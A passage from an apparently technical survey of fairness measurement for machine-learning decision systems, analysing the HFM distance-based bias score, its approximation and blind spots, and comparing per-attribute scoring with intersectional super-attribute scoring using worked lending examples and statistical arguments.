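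A second algorithm runs these steps for each attribute and takes the maximum or mean of the results.

The shortcut works because people who are close together stay close on any line. People who are far apart can also land near each other, but this is unlikely when the difference in distance is large. Bian and Luo prove that if one person is $r_1$ away and another is a longer distance $r_2$ away, a random line reverses their order with probability below $r_1/r_2$. If the second person is ten times as far away as the first, the probability is below 10%.

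The estimated distance can be too large but never too small, because the algorithm searches only a few candidates for the nearest person and may miss someone closer. So it keeps the smallest estimate instead of averaging them. An evaluator could get a tighter estimate from the same comparisons by keeping each person's smallest distance over all the lines before taking the maximum or average. The score can still be too high or too low, because it divides one overestimate by another.

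Sorting $n$ people takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, and the neighbour search adds a fixed number of comparisons per person. The total running time for $m$ attributes is of order $m \, m_1 n(\log n + m_2)$, which is linear in $m$.

On small datasets, the constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ can make the approximation need more distance calculations than the direct method. Bian and colleagues set $m_1$ to 25 and $m_2$ to twice the base-10 logarithm of $n$, rounded up. For sex in their largest dataset, which has 30,162 people, the approximation needs at most 27 million calculations, while the direct method needs 199 million, one for each pair of a man and a woman. For their smallest dataset, with 118 people, the approximation could need up to 59,000 calculations, while the direct method needs 3,400. With two groups of equal size, the approximation starts to save calculations at about 3,000 people.

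The reported timings fit this. In a workshop poster, *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, Bian, Luo and Xu (2024) plotted times on a scale up to 1,200 seconds for the approximation but only 150 for direct calculation, so some approximate runs must have been much slower. Bian and Luo found worthwhile savings mainly on large datasets, where their method also took less time than EarlyBreak, an existing algorithm that computes the exact distance.

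According to the poster, the correlations between approximate and exact distances across all attributes are 0.973 for the maximum and 0.983 for the average. The distances agree well, but the scores are logarithms of ratios close to 1, so a small error in one distance can be large relative to the score. If one distance were 5% too large and the other exact, the score would shift by 0.02, which is more than any maximum score in the results below. Equal relative errors in both distances would cancel, but the errors are not guaranteed to be equal. For a dataset of a few thousand people, the exact calculation is the better choice.

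The estimate also has a theoretical guarantee of accuracy, but this depends on the data being evenly spread. Bian and Luo call this a strong assumption and say that nobody can verify it directly for real data. When people form tight clusters, the guarantee may not be useful, although the estimate is still an upper bound.

### The experiments

Bian and colleagues used five public datasets. Ricci contains promotion exam results for 118 firefighters and comes from a US court case about racial discrimination. Credit covers 1,000 German borrowers. Income is the Adult census dataset. The other two, PPR and PPVR, are versions of the COMPAS data on reoffending and violent reoffending, with 6,167 and 4,010 people. All except Ricci have two sensitive attributes.

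They trained several kinds of model, including two designed to be fair, and compared HFM with three common single-attribute measures, an extended form of demographic parity, and *discriminative risk*, which is the share of people whose prediction changes when the evaluator alters their sensitive attributes. The table below shows some of the results for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The demographic-parity column gives the difference in favourable-prediction rates between the privileged group and everyone else.

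| Dataset | Attribute | Demographic parity | HFM, maximum | HFM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 0.0395 | −0.0185 | −0.0170 |
| Income | Sex | 0.0886 | −0.0033 | −0.0073 |
| Income | Both | | −0.0041 | −0.0107 |
| PPR | Sex | 0.1861 | −0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| PPR | Race | 0.1891 | −0.0050 | −0.0154 |
| Ricci | Race | 0.3112 | 0.0000 | 0.0016 |

On the income data, the model's rates of predicted high income differ by about 9 percentage points between men and women. The maximum score for sex is slightly negative because the predictions put the groups 0.8% closer together than the labels did. Across the five test rounds, this score had a standard deviation of 0.0071, over twice its size, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The two columns are consistent because demographic parity measures the whole difference in the predictions, while HFM measures only the change from the labels.

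Nobody knows the true level of discrimination in these models, so Bian and colleagues tested the fairness measures indirectly. They perturbed the data, recorded how much each model's performance changed, and checked which measures correlated with the change. The average version of HFM usually did better than the maximum version. Its correlation with the change in accuracy was about half that of discriminative risk, but discriminative risk had an advantage in this test because it counts predictions that change under a perturbation. Extended demographic parity, which takes the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, is a more informative comparison. Its averaged form correlated slightly better with the changes than HFM did, so on this evidence the much simpler measure is at least as good.

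Bian and Luo also used each measure to choose among trained models, with 95% of the weight on fairness and 5% on error. The models chosen using HFM had the best test accuracy but did relatively poorly on discriminative risk. They attribute this to HFM not accounting for bias already in the data.

### What a score near zero can hide

A model that copies biased labels perfectly has $D_f = D$ and scores exactly zero. The Ricci model came close to this, reproducing 99.6% of the labels. Its score by race was 0.0000, although its rates of favourable predictions differed by 31 percentage points and altering the recorded race changed 52% of its predictions. The accuracy figure fits the 95 people used for training in each round, not the 23 held back for testing, so this row probably describes training data, which would explain the close match. Bian and Luo write that a model that scores zero isn't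 necessarily fair and advise using other measures alongside theirs. They leave open how to interpret the many zeros and negative values they observed.

Negative scores can also come from a model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction. LightGBM did this on PPVR, where its F1 score (a measure of how well it finds the positive cases) was only 2%. Its average HFM scores there, −0.056 for sex and −0.079 for race, were the lowest for any dataset. Giving everyone the same decision removes differences between groups, but an auditor who saw only the scores might think the model had corrected a bias.

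The scores are also small by construction. A yes-or-no outcome adds at most 1 to a squared distance, while the income data have 98 features after preprocessing. Let $R$ be the value of $D^{\max}$ when the outcome is left out and only the features count. Adding the outcomes, whether labels or predictions, gives a distance between $R$ and $\sqrt{R^2+1}$. The maximum score therefore can't exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{R^2}\right)$$

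in either direction. For $R = 2$ the limit is 0.048, and for $R = 3$ it is 0.023. An evaluator who borrowed a pass mark of 0.1 from another measure would pass every such model, whatever it decided.

This limit also shows how an outlier can distort the score. One applicant whose finances resemble nobody's in the other groups raises $R$ and pushes the score towards zero, however the model treats everyone else. Bian and colleagues chose the maximum to avoid overly optimistic results, but they acknowledge that it is more sensitive to noise than the average. Because the outlier enters both $D$ and $D_f$, the maximum can itself make the results overly optimistic.

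A more basic weakness is that the measure depends only on finding one similar person in another group with the same outcome, not on how many there are. Suppose the lender in the running example had recorded only the sex and race of its 1,000 applicants. Every approved woman would be at distance zero from an approved man, and every rejected woman from a rejected man. The same would hold by race. All three models would have $D_f = 0$, although Model 1 approves 70% of white men and 35% of Black women. Real files contain other features, which make exact matches rarer, but a few well-treated members of a group can still be the nearest neighbours of many people outside it.

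The measure also misses disparities that exist only between combined groups. For example, among applicants who are alike in every other feature, a model might approve all the white women and Black men and reject all the white men and Black women. The distance leaves out all the sensitive attributes, as the code in ApproxBias' *Getting started*, the guide to Bian and colleagues' software, shows. Each approved white woman therefore has an approved Black man at distance zero, and each rejected white man has a rejected Black woman at distance zero. Both pairs differ in sex and race, so $D_f$ is zero for each attribute, in both the maximum and average versions. If the labels also give a distance of zero, Bian and Luo's convention for the earlier version sets the score to 0 and counts the model as unbiased. If the labels give any larger distance, the logarithm is minus infinity, the best possible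 score.

Merging sex and race into a super-attribute would not fix this. The nearest person outside the group of white women could still be an approved Black man, so the distance would remain zero. A super-attribute reveals the disparity only if the measure compares the combined groups' rates.

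## Separate scores compared with one super-attribute

The main practical argument for separate scoring is that merging attributes spreads the same people over many more groups, and an evaluator can only compare the groups' rates if each group has enough people.

### Counting the groups

Suppose there are five sensitive attributes with four values each. Separate scoring then has 5 × 4 = 20 groups, while the super-attribute has 4⁵ = 1,024. If 10,000 people apply, a single-attribute group has 2,500 members on average and a combined group has fewer than 10.

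Realistic lists of attributes lead to similar numbers. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that a census or social survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. That makes 33 single-attribute groups and 840 combined groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combined groups for a European audit that covers three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities but leaves out age. Scoring the same attributes separately would need 30 groups.

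People are also spread unevenly across groups, so the smallest group shrinks much faster than the average one as attributes are added. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each group of the Adult census data. With gender alone, the smaller group had 9,216 people. Adding nationality (US or other) left 963 people in the smallest group, and adding race left 5.

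A super-attribute also leaves out groups defined by only some of its attributes. If an evaluator merges sex, race and age, there is a group for Black women in each age band but none for Black women as a whole. Covering every combination of one or more of the five attributes would take 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 groups, because each attribute can either take one of its four values or be left unspecified.

### Gaps that arise by chance

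Small groups have noisy rates, and the largest gap picks out the two noisiest extremes. Suppose a lender treats everyone alike and approves each of 1,600 applicants with probability 0.5. There are four two-valued attributes, and each of the 16 combined groups has 100 members. The standard error of one group's approval rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

The rates approximately follow a normal distribution. The highest and lowest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 3.53 standard errors on average, so the expected intersectional gap is 3.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.18, even though the true gap is zero.

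Under separate scoring, each attribute divides the applicants into two groups of 800. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{800} + \frac{0.25}{800}} = 0.025.$$

The absolute value of such a difference averages 0.80 standard errors, or 0.02. With equal cells, the four differences are nearly independent, and the largest absolute difference averages 1.46 standard errors, so the expected maximum per-attribute gap is 1.46 × 0.025 ≈ 0.04.

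With a pass mark of 0.10, this perfectly fair lender would fail on the intersectional gap about 98% of the time and almost never on the separate scores. The lender would need about 37,000 applicants to bring the expected intersectional gap down to the level that separate scoring reaches with 1,600. More data also helps less when there are more attributes. If the lender had 102,400 applicants and five attributes of four values each, each of the 1,024 combined groups would still have 100 members. The expected intersectional gap would be about 0.32, while the largest per-attribute gap would be about 0.01.

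The same upward bias affects other ways of summarising differences between groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six summaries, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance of the groups' rates. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, gave each group a known true rate, and drew the outcomes 1,000 times. All six summaries overstated the true disparity on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age simply because the dataset has 40 languages and only 15 age bands.

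For the variance, the size of the error has an exact formula. Write $\mu_k$ for the true rate of group $k$, $r_k$ for its observed rate, $\sigma_k$ for the standard error of $r_k$, and $K$ for the number of groups. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(r)] = \operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

To correct the observed variance, an evaluator estimates the last term and subtracts it. In the example with 16 groups, the observed variance and the last term both average 0.0025, so the corrected variance averages about zero, as it should. The largest difference has no equally simple correction, so anyone who wants an unbiased figure has to report the variance instead, which is harder to explain to a lender or a court.

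The bootstrap intervals recommended earlier for the aggregate score can be unreliable here, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. With 100 groups of 50 people and no real differences between groups, Lum and colleagues found that none of 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value. When the groups did differ, 15% of the intervals contained it. Correcting for both sources of noise raised these figures to 99.7% and 94.9%.

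Separate scoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a single attribute can also have very small groups. In the Adult test data, American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the sample, and people over 85 only 0.1%. Lum and colleagues trained a model on this dataset and measured how much its true-positive rates varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated real disparities on both attributes, but the corrected intervals included zero.

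Sensitivity to noise also depends on the summary. As Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) point out in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, the largest difference uses only the two most extreme groups. The Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, uses all of them. For the fair lender with 16 groups of 100, the expected Gini index is about 0.05, and adding more groups of the same size would hardly raise it. But the index is a rescaled average of pairwise differences, so it is subject to the dilution described earlier.

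### The resolution limit

Researchers have begun to call this difficulty the *resolution limit* of intersectional fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines it as the point where the statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes it as the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size.

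For the lender with 1,600 applicants and an approval rate of 0.5, the approval rate of a group of 800 must differ from everyone else's by about 0.05 to be statistically significant in a single test at the 5% level. The difference must be 0.10 for a group of 100 and 0.20 for a group of 25. With 16 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 56%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but the difference for a group of 100 must then be 0.15.

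*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the limit for very small groups. If a lender rejects 30% of all applicants, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the evidence shows a disadvantage. If it rejects half of all applicants, it must reject 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. No result from a smaller group could show discrimination, because the lender could too easily reject every member by chance. For a random group of 10, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

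Their audit method adapts to group size. It compares each group's favourable-decision rate with everyone else's and counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions on both sides. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation:

1. Start from a prior that treats all possible combinations of rates as equally likely.
2. Update the prior with the four counts.
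3. Draw many possible pairs of rates from the result and take the difference within each pair.
4. Report a violation if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the method with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the Adult and COMPAS data, retraining the model on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed threshold indicated a violation in about half the splits, while their test produced the same result in every split. In a large Adult group, the test detected a disparity that was below the threshold.

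The second result also shows a weakness of significance testing. In a large enough group, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to decide how large a gap matters. In a small group, a non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness, and an auditor who reports it as "no violation" may reassure people whom the system treats badly.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that reflects both the size of a disparity and its certainty. The *significant excess* of a disparity is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. Model 1 in the running example has a sex gap of 0.15 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.21, so its significant excess is 0.09. The paper averages this score over all groups. Groups too small to show a significant disparity contribute zeros, so splitting the population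 more finely can lower the average without changing any decision.

The same paper warns of *fairness overfitting*, where developers train a model to remove differences that are only noise, which makes its predictions worse for no benefit. An auditor who demands repairs because of a noisy intersectional gap can cause the same harm.

### Finding and prioritising the attribute behind a gap

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, give three arguments against merging besides noise. A merged attribute gives similar weight to all the original attributes, so the user can't tolerate more inequality on one than on another. Merging also makes it hard to trace an effect back to the original attribute behind it. Finally, some attributes may deserve attention first, for example gender before age.

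Their own measure is a sum of separate scores. For each attribute, it finds the group whose predicted scores differ most from the whole population's. The difference is the average distance between the two distributions' quantiles:

$$\mathcal{U}_i(f) = \max_{a_i}\int_0^1 \lvert Q_f(u) - Q_{f\mid a_i}(u)\rvert\,du, \qquad \mathcal{U}(f) = \sum_i \mathcal{U}_i(f).$$

Here $Q_f(u)$ is the predicted score below which a share $u$ of the population falls, and $Q_{f\mid a_i}(u)$ is the same score within one group. The user can set a target for each attribute, such as cutting gender unfairness to 20% of its original level and age unfairness to 50%.

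These objections apply mainly to repairing a model. An evaluator who has the approval rate and size of every combined group can calculate the approval rate for each sex and each race, and so can still score the two attributes separately. Merging the attributes loses information only if the report gives just the final number.

The per-attribute gaps can also point to the wrong attribute. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, whatever their sex. If the applicants are 400 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 400 Black women, the lender approves 64% of men and 46% of women. Separate scoring gives a sex gap of 0.18, although sex plays no part in the decisions. The four combined rates would show this, since men and women of the same race have the same rate.

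Hu and colleagues also state that correcting one attribute after another leads to the same predictor as correcting all combined groups together. This can't be true in general. Suppose predicted scores followed the pattern of Model 2, which favours white women and Black men. Scores would already match between the sexes and between the races, so correcting the attributes in turn would change nothing, while a joint correction would bring the four groups' scores together.

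### Computing cost

Separate scoring can also be faster, though this matters more for training a model than for auditing one. In *Mitigating Intersectional Fairness*, Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of FaUCI (Fairness Under Constraints Injection), which adds a penalty for unfairness while a neural network trains. The exhaustive version calculates the penalty over all combined groups, and the fast version uses only the single-attribute groups. As attributes are added, the computation required grows exponentially for the exhaustive version and linearly for the fast one.

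On the Adult data, the fast version took much less time per training round. More surprisingly, its models were about as accurate as those of the exhaustive version, and about as fair between combined groups. Magnini and colleagues acknowledge that theory doesn't guarantee this result, and one dataset is weak evidence that the shortcut will work elsewhere. They call for tests on more realistic data, more attributes and other fairness measures.

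An audit of finished decisions does not have this computational problem. The evaluator can go through the file once, add each person to the count for their combined group, and ignore combinations that nobody belongs to. A file of 10,000 people has at most 10,000 occupied groups, even if a million combinations are possible. Merging would also save time for the distance-based measure described earlier, because each person would need one nearest-neighbour search instead of one per attribute. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that studying every subgroup separately might become computationally infeasible. That concern applies when each group needs its own constraint or model, but not when it needs only a count.

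### Attributes that nobody recorded together

Separate scoring is possible when each attribute is recorded with the decisions but the attributes aren't recorded together, whereas a super-attribute can't be built from such data. For example, an employer might have promotion decisions by sex in its payroll records but by ethnicity only in an anonymous survey. A lender might publish approval rates by race and by age but not by the two combined.

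Missing answers create a milder version of the problem. If 20% of applicants skip each of five questions, independently of the other questions, separate scoring can use data from 80% of applicants for each attribute, while the super-attribute can use only the 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% who answered all five. The super-attribute loses even more usable data if members of some groups are less willing to answer.

### The case for merging

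The super-attribute compares every fully specified combination, and it can be statistically stronger than separate scoring, despite the noise. If the earlier lender with 1,600 applicants approves 10% of one combined group of 100 and 50% of everyone else, the combined group lowers the approval rate of each single-attribute group it belongs to. It makes up an eighth of each, so it lowers their rates by 0.40/8 = 0.05. Each per-attribute gap is then 0.05, which is only two standard errors from zero and well below a pass mark of 0.10. Compared directly, the combined group's rate is 0.40 below everyone else's, a gap of about twelve standard errors.

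If the lender instead approved all women at a rate 0.05 lower than men, separate scoring would do better. The sex gap would still be two standard errors, but the gap between any one combined group of women and the matching group of men would be less than one standard error. Separate scoring is better than the super-attribute at finding broad, mild disadvantage, but worse at finding severe disadvantage in one combination.

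With few attributes, the noise may not matter. The running example has four combined groups of 250. At a rate of 0.5, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 0.07, far below Model 3's intersectional gap of 0.40.

Small groups may also be the ones most at risk. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in housing. They treat small group size as both a statistical and a moral problem. The statistical problem is greatest for a group with one member, where a model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. Measures designed to cope with small numbers can also hold small groups to a lower standard, which is the moral problem.

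Their main example is a measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, the measure doesn't protect a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, because even the largest possible disparity would pass. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this violates *minimal justice*, the principle that a fairness standard shouldn't be lower for some groups, such as those that have faced discrimination.

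Weighting each group's disparity by its share of the data also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on small groups. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collected more data until the group made up 20%, and both accuracy figures stayed the same, the weighted disparity would rise to 0.14.

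The same objection applies to separate scoring, which also weights a combined group by its share. In the example above, a difference of 0.40 for one combined group became a gap of 0.05 because that group made up an eighth of each larger group. The weighting is harder to notice in separate scoring because it isn't written explicitly in any formula.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. They calculate a range for each group's accuracy $m$ from its size $n$:

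$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

An optimist assumes the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and so uses the upper end of the range. A pessimist requires proof and uses the lower end. If a model is right for 80% of a group of 100, the range runs from 0.73 to 0.87. For a group of 10, it runs from 0.59 to slightly above 1, which in practice means 1. If the required accuracy is 0.85, the optimist would pass both groups and the pessimist would fail both. If it is 0.70, the pessimist would pass the larger group but still fail the smaller one, which gives the developer a reason to collect more data on the smaller group.

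The optimist's rule can have the opposite effect, because more data narrows the range and may expose a failure. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on 18 public datasets and found that both scores tended to rise with more data. But the additional data also went into training the models, which became more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer should expect from collecting more evaluation data about a fixed model.

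### Reducing the noise and what it costs

An evaluator who chooses the super-attribute can reduce the noise in three main ways.

*Smoothing* adds a few imaginary people to each group. Adding $\alpha$ imaginary approvals and $\alpha$ imaginary rejections to a group of $n$ applicants with $s$ approvals gives a smoothed rate of $(s + \alpha)/(n + 2\alpha)$. Foulds and colleagues describe this as a simple baseline that avoids rates of zero, which make ratios between groups infinite or undefined. But it moves every rate towards 0.5, whatever the system's overall rate. With $\alpha = 1$, a group of five with no approvals gets a rate of 0.14, which would appear better than average if the lender approves only 10% of all applicants. Heavier smoothing also hides real disparities, and with many attributes the smoothed estimates can fail altogether.

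*Pooling* estimates a small group's rate partly from data on larger groups, usually through a regression. The estimate for Black women then depends partly on the rates for women and for Black people. This works well if the attributes don't interact. If they do, pooling understates the interaction, which is the effect the evaluator wants to find, unless the small group has enough data of its own to outweigh the data from the larger groups.

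*A minimum group size* is the easiest rule to explain. The evaluator scores only groups with, say, at least 100 members and leaves out the others or merges them. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with the "other" category in the Adult data because both had very few members. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* concedes that neglecting small groups is a real failing but maintains that evaluating every group with enough data still has merit. A report that uses a minimum size should list the groups it left out and their sizes, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a pass.

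When one file contains all the attributes, an evaluator can easily calculate both kinds of score. The table shows which to weight more heavily. The group sizes are rough guides for a pass mark of about 0.10, and a stricter mark needs larger groups.

| | Favours separate scoring | Favours the super-attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Size of combined groups | Many have fewer than 100 members | Nearly all have several hundred members |
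| Suspected disadvantage | Mild, affecting everyone with one attribute value | Severe, affecting one combination |
| Records | Attributes in separate files, or many missing answers | One nearly complete file |
| Relation between attributes | Close to independent among the people scored | Strongly related, so that one gap can reflect another attribute |
| Purpose | Setting a mark or priority for each attribute | Finding the worst-treated combined group |
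| Computing | A penalty recalculated throughout training, with many attributes | A single audit of finished decisions |
| Claim the result must support | Fairness by sex and by race, each taken alone | Fairness to combined groups such as Black women |

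## What separate scores miss

Separate scores can miss a disparity between combined groups, and they can show a gap on an attribute that has no influence on the decisions. Both errors occur because each single-attribute rate is an average of combined-group rates.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Model 2 in the running example approves 80% of white women and Black men, but 20% of white men and Black women. These differences cancel out when race and gender are scored separately, so every rule for combining the two scores gives zero, even though the intersectional gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

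In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*. The grouping of applicants in an audit can decide whether a disparity appears, just as the grouping of voters in gerrymandered electoral districts decides who wins. Yang and colleagues note that Kearns and colleagues illustrated the problem with a rule resembling "exclusive or" in logic. Model 2 has the same pattern, favouring applicants who are either women or Black but not both.

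In Duong and Conrad's example of four people, the gap for each attribute was also zero, but the intersectional gap was 1. So with four groups of equal size, the gap for each attribute can be zero whatever the size of the intersectional gap.

Scoring pairs of attributes as well as single ones can still miss unfairness. Suppose a lender records sex, race and disability, and all eight combined groups are the same size. It approves only applicants who fit exactly one or all three of the descriptions "woman", "Black" and "disabled". Among Black women, it approves those with a disability and refuses those without one, so the approval rate is 0.50. The rate is also 0.50 for every other pair of values and for every single value. Only a comparison of all eight groups reveals that the lender approves everyone in four of them and nobody in the other four.

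Separate scores can understate disparities even when no effects cancel out. In Model 1, sex and race don't interact, but Black women bear both disadvantages. Their approval rate is 0.35 below white men's, while the larger per-attribute gap is 0.20. Reporting that maximum as the system's worst disparity would understate it by 0.15.

### How an accurate model can end up there

Exact cancellation can arise without anyone planning it, although the word "gerrymandering" suggests intent. In an example by Yang and colleagues, it arises from the ordinary aim of making as few errors as possible while meeting demographic parity on each attribute.

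In a lending example, applicants have three two-valued attributes, which combine to form eight groups of equal size. For each attribute, 60% of applicants with one value would repay, compared with 40% of those with the other. The table sorts the groups by how many of the three higher-repaying values their members have.

| Higher-repaying values | Number of groups | Would repay | Approved, parity on each attribute | Approved, parity across combined groups |
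|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.656 | 0.384 |

The calculation assumes that the lender can tell who would repay, so it makes errors only to achieve parity. Under parity on each attribute, every single-attribute group has an approval rate of 0.50, and the lender decides wrongly on 10% of applicants. The intersectional gap is 0.656 − 0.384 = 0.272.

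The lender makes all its errors in two of the eight groups. Refusing someone with all three higher-repaying values narrows the gap on all three attributes at once, while refusing someone with only two of them narrows two gaps but widens the third. The lender therefore makes the fewest errors by refusing many good applicants in the top group, which has all three values, and approving many bad ones in the bottom group, which has none. The group most likely to repay ends up with a lower approval rate than the group least likely to repay.

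Achieving parity across all combined groups raises the error rate to 14.8%. A developer judged only on accuracy and separate scores would have a reason to prefer the first solution, even without intending to disadvantage any combined group.

### Why parity across combined groups carries over

The guarantee does hold in the other direction, because a single-attribute rate is a weighted average of combined-group rates. The same reasoning covers systems that only come close to parity. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. If $r_g$ is the rate for a larger group $g$, such as all women, and $r_c$ is the rate in each combined group $c$ within it, then

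$$\min_c r_c \le r_g \le \max_c r_c.$$

The rate for every single-attribute group lies between the lowest and highest rates for the intersectional groups, so the gap for any one attribute cannot exceed the intersectional gap.

Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, prove this by starting with the fully specified groups and leaving one attribute unspecified, then two, and so on. At each step the lowest rate cannot fall and the highest cannot rise, so the largest difference between groups never grows and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest never falls. They extend the result to true-positive rates, false-positive rates, precision and accuracy, using the same proof with different weights.

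The inequality holds for the observed rates in any dataset, however small the groups, as long as the evaluator uses raw counts and includes everyone. It can fail when the evaluator excludes groups below a minimum size. Suppose a lender approves half of every combined group large enough to score. Of its 1,000 female applicants, 100 belong to groups too small to score, and it approves only 10% of those. The intersectional gap among the scored groups is zero, but the approval rate is 0.46 for women and 0.50 for men. Smoothing the rates of small groups can also break the inequality.

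Because the inequality always holds, an intersectional gap larger than the per-attribute gaps is not in itself evidence of bias. Chance can produce one, as it did for the fair lender with 1,600 applicants. Filippi and colleagues show that in a perfectly fair system with groups of equal size, each two-valued attribute added to the group definitions doubles the variance of the observed rates.

### Differential fairness

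Foulds and colleagues apply the same idea to ratios. Their measure, *differential fairness*, limits how much the probability of any decision can vary between combined groups. A system is $\varepsilon$-differentially fair if

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(D = d \mid s_i)}{P(D = d \mid s_j)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every decision $d$ and every pair of combined groups $s_i$ and $s_j$ that have members. The score is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this, and zero means perfect parity. The full definition requires the condition to hold for every distribution of applicants that the evaluator considers plausible. An auditor with a single file can apply it to the observed rates.

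Foulds and colleagues started from the 80% rule, a US guideline that treats a ratio of favourable-decision rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.22. Unlike that rule, their measure also compares refusal rates. Under Model 1, white men are approved at 0.70/0.35 = 2.00 times the rate of Black women, and Black women are refused at 0.65/0.30 = 2.17 times the rate of white men. The larger ratio determines the score, so $\varepsilon = \ln 2.17 = 0.77$.

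| | Largest per-attribute gap | Intersectional gap | Largest $\varepsilon$ for one attribute | $\varepsilon$ for combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The $\varepsilon$ for the combined groups is also an upper limit on the $\varepsilon$ for each attribute alone. Every single-attribute probability lies between the lowest and highest combined-group probabilities, so the ratio of two single-attribute probabilities can't exceed the largest ratio between combined groups. Protecting the combined groups therefore also gives women as a whole the protection that Foulds and colleagues wanted for them.

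The formula is adapted from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any individual. Here it limits how much a decision reveals about the applicant's group. Learning the decision can change someone's estimate of the odds that the applicant belongs to one combined group rather than another by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 4 for Model 2.

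Including refusals makes the measure strict when nearly everyone is approved. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the approval ratio is 1.02, but the second group's refusal rate is three times as high. That gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1.10, higher than Model 3's, even though the approval rates differ by only two percentage points. This strictness is useful if refusal does serious harm, but the figure could mislead a reader who doesn't know whether approvals or refusals produced it.

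Yang and colleagues give a more general condition under which fairness carries over from combined groups to larger ones. They describe each group with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each prediction occurs with each true outcome. The matrix for all women is a weighted average of the matrices for white women and Black women. Fairness carries over if the measure of unfairness is *quasiconvex*, which means that its value for an average of several matrices is never higher than its highest value for any one of them. The difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate meets this condition. The appendix to their preprint misprints the term as "quasiconcave", which would reverse its meaning.

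### Where weighting by group size breaks the guarantee

The proof works only for measures that treat a group's rate the same way regardless of the group's size. Under size-weighted measures, such as the one by Kearns and colleagues described earlier, a good score across combined groups therefore guarantees very little about single attributes.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, give a simple counterexample. Their subject is clustering, in which an algorithm sorts people into clusters of similar members. They want every combined group to be spread across the clusters in the same proportions as the whole population. For a combined group $s$ with share $\pi_s$ of the population, let $p_k$ be the share of all people in cluster $k$ and $p_{k \mid s}$ the share of the group in that cluster. Their score is

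$$\Delta = \max_s \, \pi_s \sum_k \lvert p_k - p_{k \mid s} \rvert.$$

The example has 256 people, one for each combination of eight two-valued attributes. If the two clusters are "approved" and "refused" and the first attribute is sex, the lender approves every woman and refuses every man. Half of all applicants are in each cluster, so each combined group has a disparity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Multiplying this by the group's share of applicants gives a score of 1/256, or about 0.004. The same formula gives 1/2 for women as a whole. The lender decides entirely by sex, yet its score across combined groups is almost perfect. Each further two-valued attribute would halve that score without changing the score for sex.

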